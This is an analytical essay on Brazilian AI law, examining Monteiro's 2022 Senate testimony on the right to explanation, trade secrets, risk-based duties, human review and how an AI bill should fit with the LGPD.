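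Many of the filter's decisions, such as blocking a payment that the customer can approve by phone a moment later, would not justify fifteen minutes of anyone's time. Miragem's audit suits these decisions better. If the filter wrongly blocks payments from one region, an audit of the whole system can find the pattern, while hundreds of reviewers working on separate complaints might each see only a few odd cases. Human review suits the loan better, because an audit could show that the bank's program treats applicants fairly on the whole and still leave the woman with a wrong decision. The loan also matters enough to her, and is probably worth enough to the bank, to justify a person's time.

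Miragem's criteria are therefore better than those in §3. An organisation's size and the volume of its processing help predict what human review would cost the company, but not how badly a mistake would harm the person. A small lender's refusal can do as much damage as a large bank's. Monteiro's thesis considers both the cost of a review and the harm from a bad decision, so his position is closer to Miragem's than to the blanket right he described in 2018. The Senate's AI bill also ties human review to risk, so a small lender could not avoid the duty merely by being small. But a person harmed by a system outside the high-risk category would have no right to a human reviewer, however serious the harm.

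## What he told the Senate's jurists in May 2022

Monteiro addressed the commission of jurists by video on the afternoon of 12 May 2022, as one of four speakers on a panel about transparency, human intervention and bias. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list him under both Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter. He introduced himself as Twitter's privacy and data protection lead and a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, and said that much of his talk came from his doctoral research. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), he moves between these roles, explaining the law as a scholar and then describing what "we at Twitter" want, so it is not always clear whose view he is giving. This ambiguity matters most for trade secrets and the burden of regulation, because Twitter had a commercial interest in both.

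He took it as given that Brazilian law already contains a right to explanation, and told the jurists that the main challenge was to put it into practice.

### Explanation without source code

His definition was close to the one in his thesis, but he added that people should be able to understand the information within their own context and "limits of cognition". Under this definition, a company that gives someone accurate information has not explained anything if that person can't understand it.

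For the same reason, he separated explanation from the publication of source code, the instructions that programmers write. Few people who have been refused a loan could read the code. In the thesis he argues that even an expert might learn little from it. A large company's code is hard to understand and takes a whole team of engineers to maintain. In machine learning, where a program finds patterns in examples, the code may be routine mathematics, while the program's behaviour depends on its training data.

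Access to the code can still be useful. Monteiro's thesis describes a labour case against the ride-hailing company 99 in which the judge ordered an audit of the algorithm to find out how it distributed rides, how it set drivers' pay, and whether it favoured drivers who had better ratings or accepted more rides. The driver and the judge need only the answers to those questions, though an auditor might well need the code to find them.

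Fernanda Viegas of Google had given the commission some evidence for this view that morning. Google Flights predicted fares accurately, but travellers ignored its advice. A simple message that today was a good day to buy sounded to them like a sales pitch. The team then gave more detail, telling users that prices were unlikely to fall and had a 75% chance of rising by $17 within five days. Users found this confusing and stressful. The team finally succeeded with a chart that showed whether today's fare was low, typical or high for the route, along with past prices.

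The story supports Monteiro's warning that too much information can defeat its purpose. But Google judged success by whether people trusted and used the feature. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know whether the system deserves trust, and an explanation designed to win trust may not help with that.

### Trade secrets and other obstacles

Monteiro named three sources of opacity. Companies keep their systems secret to protect their business. Understanding a system requires knowledge of mathematics and programming that most people lack. And some machine learning is opaque by nature, so even its developers can't fully trace how it reached a result. He also described the limited capacity of supervisory bodies as an obstacle and asked for them to have more resources and autonomy. At the time, the ANPD was still part of the office of the President.

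Short of time, he discussed only trade secrets in detail. He told the jurists that the term appears in 14 passages of the LGPD, which he took as a sign of how much legislators cared about protecting such secrets. That count seems slightly high, as the current text refers to commercial and industrial secrecy twelve times, in Articles 6, 9, 10, 18, 19, 20, 38, 48 and 55-J (twice each in 19, 20 and 55-J), and to "business" secrecy once, also in Article 55-J. The difference doesn't weaken his point about the legislators. But most of these passages only make a duty to disclose subject to secrecy, with no rule for which should prevail when the two conflict.

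He called for a balance, arguing that operational details could overwhelm the people who had asked for them or help others manipulate the system. The risk of manipulation is real for a fraud filter, because a fraudster who knows its thresholds can stay just below them. It is weaker for a mortgage rate, because a customer who learns that late payments raise the rate and starts paying on time has not tricked the bank.

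Monteiro takes a firmer line in the thesis, where he writes that secrecy must not be used to avoid transparency duties. He points to explanations that relate a system's inputs to its results without revealing how it works. For instance, a bank could tell a customer that the rate would have been lower without two late payments, and still keep its formula secret. He did not mention this option to the jurists, although it would have addressed much of the concern he raised.

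He did say that existing legal tools could overcome the obstacles "in some measure", and listed transparency duties, impact reports (in which a company assesses the risks of its own data processing) and the authorities' powers to obtain information. That qualification matters because the LGPD gives the ANPD the power to demand impact reports, so two of his three tools depend on a body whose weakness he counted among the obstacles.

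### Risk, opacity and the person asking

In Monteiro's method, how much explanation a system requires depends on how risky and opaque it is. He could only sketch the method in his four-minute reply to questions, but he sets it out fully in the thesis.

Risk is low if a mistake is unlikely and would cause no more than annoyance. It is moderate if mistakes are plausible, or if they would noticeably affect someone's property, reputation or access to goods but are easy to reverse. It is high if the system is likely to fail, or if a failure could severely harm people's fundamental rights or health. Opacity also has three levels. Anyone can follow the simplest systems from input to result, while others take technical knowledge to follow. In a "black box", even experts can see only what goes in and what comes out. The riskier and more opaque a system is, the more its operator must do to explain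 it and prevent harm.

Monteiro applies the scales to facial recognition in policing, programs that allocate work on delivery apps, and fraud checks on social benefits. He treats facial recognition as a black box and the other two as systems an expert could interpret. He considers the risk high in all three, so the examples give little idea of what a company would owe someone for a minor decision, such as a music recommendation.

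The method is harder to apply to systems that are both high-risk and opaque, because it requires the fullest explanations for systems that are the hardest to explain. The police could tell a man that a program had matched his face to a suspect's with a certain probability, but not how it had arrived at the match. Monteiro acknowledges this difficulty and notes that critics want to ban facial recognition from policing, but he does not propose that every high-risk system be interpretable. Without such a rule, a police force could complete audits and impact reports and still be unable to explain the match to the man.

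Monteiro told the jurists that the form of an explanation depends on the recipient, because a consumer, an engineer and a regulator have different needs. He said the operator should consider the context of the decision, what the recipient needs, how complex the system is and whether the recipient can challenge the result. He also borrowed three tests from Luciano Floridi's work: an explanation should be accurate, simple and relevant.

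### A fraud check on social benefits

In the thesis, Monteiro discusses fraud checks that could, for example, stop a woman's government benefit because a database still lists a job she has left. He considers the possible harm grave because poor people may struggle to get errors corrected, and he regards some errors as certain. In Michigan, the MiDAS system cut off unemployment benefits for suspected fraud without human supervision. A state review later found that 93% of its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 were wrong.

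Monteiro says the agency should tell the woman which benefit and law are at issue, what the criteria are, what the program decided and why her profile failed. It should also tell her how likely the system is to be wrong and how to correct a mistake. He draws partly on a 1999 law on administrative procedure, which requires the government to state the facts and legal grounds for its decisions. This makes her case easier than one against a private company, because the government would owe her reasons even if the LGPD contained no right to explanation.

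The agency should also consider its recipients' age, social circumstances and ability to understand. Monteiro cites a review by Tim Miller of how people explain things in everyday life. People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and a probability alone does not satisfy them. A fraud score of 87% would tell the woman very little. It would help her more to learn that the employment database still lists her old job, and that her payments would have continued if it had been up to date.

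She needs more than an explanation, however. Monteiro models informational due process on the guarantees of a court case, and he identifies five, all with the underlying aim of preventing harm:

- **Impartiality:** the system must be free of discriminatory bias, as a judge must be neutral.
- **Information:** she can see the data behind the decision, as a party to a lawsuit can see the case file.
- **Comprehension:** she learns how the program weighed the data, which corresponds to a judge's duty to give reasons.
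- **Appeal:** she can contest the result.
- **Review:** someone other than the original decision-maker, preferably a human, reconsiders the result and has the power to change it.

Monteiro distinguishes appeal from review, and concludes that Article 20 gives people an appeal but does not guarantee a proper review, because it does not require a different decision-maker. He develops only information and comprehension into practical advice, and leaves the other three outside the scope of his research. His advice therefore does not cover the step that would restore the woman's payments.

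### The cropped photographs

At the hearing, Monteiro gave a practical example from Twitter. In October 2020, he said, users complained that the program that cropped photographs did not treat everyone equally. The company tested it and confirmed that it was unfair, though the differences were small. Twitter decided that people would choose how to crop a picture better than a program, and in May 2021 it began to show standard-format photographs uncropped on phones. That August it invited outside specialists to look for further bias in the algorithm. This is the company's own account, and he gave no figures.

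Photo cropping is an odd example for a panel on explanation, because nobody was told why the program cropped a photograph the way it did. Users noticed a pattern, and the company tested for it and then stopped letting the program decide. Monteiro drew a similar lesson, saying that changing the product may do more good than improving or explaining the model. When answering questions, he added that the long-term aim should be to give people control over the algorithms they deal with. Users can control how their photographs are cropped, but a bank can't let borrowers choose their own credit scores.

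The cropping work was part of a company-wide programme on responsible machine learning. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed the team that had led it. A new owner can end a voluntary programme within days, which is a good argument for legal duties like those the commission was considering.

Monteiro ended his speech by warning that legislation should not create further barriers to market entry, since these could produce imbalances of power that harm citizens. The concern is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more users than a start-up can. But he did not name any duty that would create such a barrier, and lighter rules would also have suited Twitter.

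Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo, had told the commission that morning that young companies have reasons to neglect work on bias and improve their product first. An exemption for start-ups would therefore remove the duty from the companies least likely to act without it. Monteiro's own risk scale offers a better solution, since a small company with a harmless product would have little to explain.

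### How an AI law should fit with the LGPD

Monteiro told the jurists that a future law should make transparency measures effective while taking account of people's cognitive limits and of trade secrets, and should set up a process for arriving at a suitable explanation. He thought that the LGPD already contained a right to explanation, so he presumably wanted the new law to build on that right and concentrate on procedure. But he did not say whether the new law should restate the right, amend Article 20 of the LGPD or leave the article alone.

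Victor Marcel Pinheiro asked whether the AI law should cover systems that decisively influence a decision without making it alone. Monteiro did not answer yes at the hearing, although he argues in his thesis that the right to explanation extends to partly automated decisions.

Bruno Miragem was more explicit, arguing that because AI works largely by processing data, an AI law whose definitions differed even slightly from the LGPD's would weaken people's protection. He also wanted Congress to settle practical details, since Súmula 550, the court's rule on credit scoring, had created a duty of transparency without specifying what information companies must give or how. Monteiro had also pointed out that people may have a right without being able to use it, but Miragem more clearly asked legislators to fix the problem.

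Bianca Kremer, who teaches digital law and works with the rights group Coding Rights, did not want the AI law to be an extension of the LGPD. She argued that bias can enter a system through its goal and its choice of variables as well as its data, and that some systems perhaps should not exist. Her example was Projeto Hórus, a Microsoft system that the Argentine province of Salta began testing in 2015 to predict teenage pregnancy. It held data on more than 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, disabilities and access to hot water. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found gross statistical errors and inflated results, but Campina Grande, in north-eastern Brazil, later tested it too.

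A girl given an explanation could learn that her neighbourhood and lack of hot water had counted against her. That would not answer Kremer's objection that perhaps the state should not make such predictions at all. Monteiro's method can classify the system as high-risk, but it mainly helps decide how to explain a system rather than whether to have one.

Diego Machado argued that people should be able to contest entire systems as well as individual results. He cited the São Paulo metro, where a court had blocked a facial recognition project after the operator failed to provide information on how it worked. The tools he listed for contesting systems included review and the LGPD's rights of access and objection. He also called for record-keeping, which he wanted the AI law to make a clear duty. He doubted the value of more detailed legislation on what an explanation must contain, because the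 techniques for producing explanations were still unreliable, and preferred to leave this to a regulator.

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Pacheco da Silva found a more specific gap in the LGPD. Article 20 §1 does not require companies to disclose whether they tested the system or tried to reduce bias. If they have not collected that information, he argued, the ANPD can't use it in an audit under §2. This is a serious problem for Monteiro's reliance on existing tools, because even with every power Monteiro asked for, the ANPD couldn't obtain test reports that companies never wrote.

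The two men also differed on what authorities should see. Monteiro wanted authorities to be able to obtain the information they needed more easily. Pacheco da Silva preferred to give them a general description of the system and a detailed account of the steps taken against harm, because he did not trust a promise of confidentiality to prevent leaks.

### His requests and the bill

The Senate's text of the AI bill resembles what Monteiro asked for in several respects. It ties the right to explanation to risk, requires plain language, protects trade secrets and gives the ANPD the leading role alongside sector regulators. No source shows that his testimony led to these provisions. The European Union's proposal already graded AI systems by risk, several other speakers recommended the same approach that day, and the LGPD already protected trade secrets.

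The bill also differs from his proposals. Monteiro wanted the content of an explanation to vary with the recipient, but Senator Pacheco's version listed what the explanation had to cover. The Senate's version gives the right to an explanation only to people affected by high-risk systems. Monteiro's definition includes society as a whole, and his method would adjust the explanation at lower levels of risk but keep the right to one.
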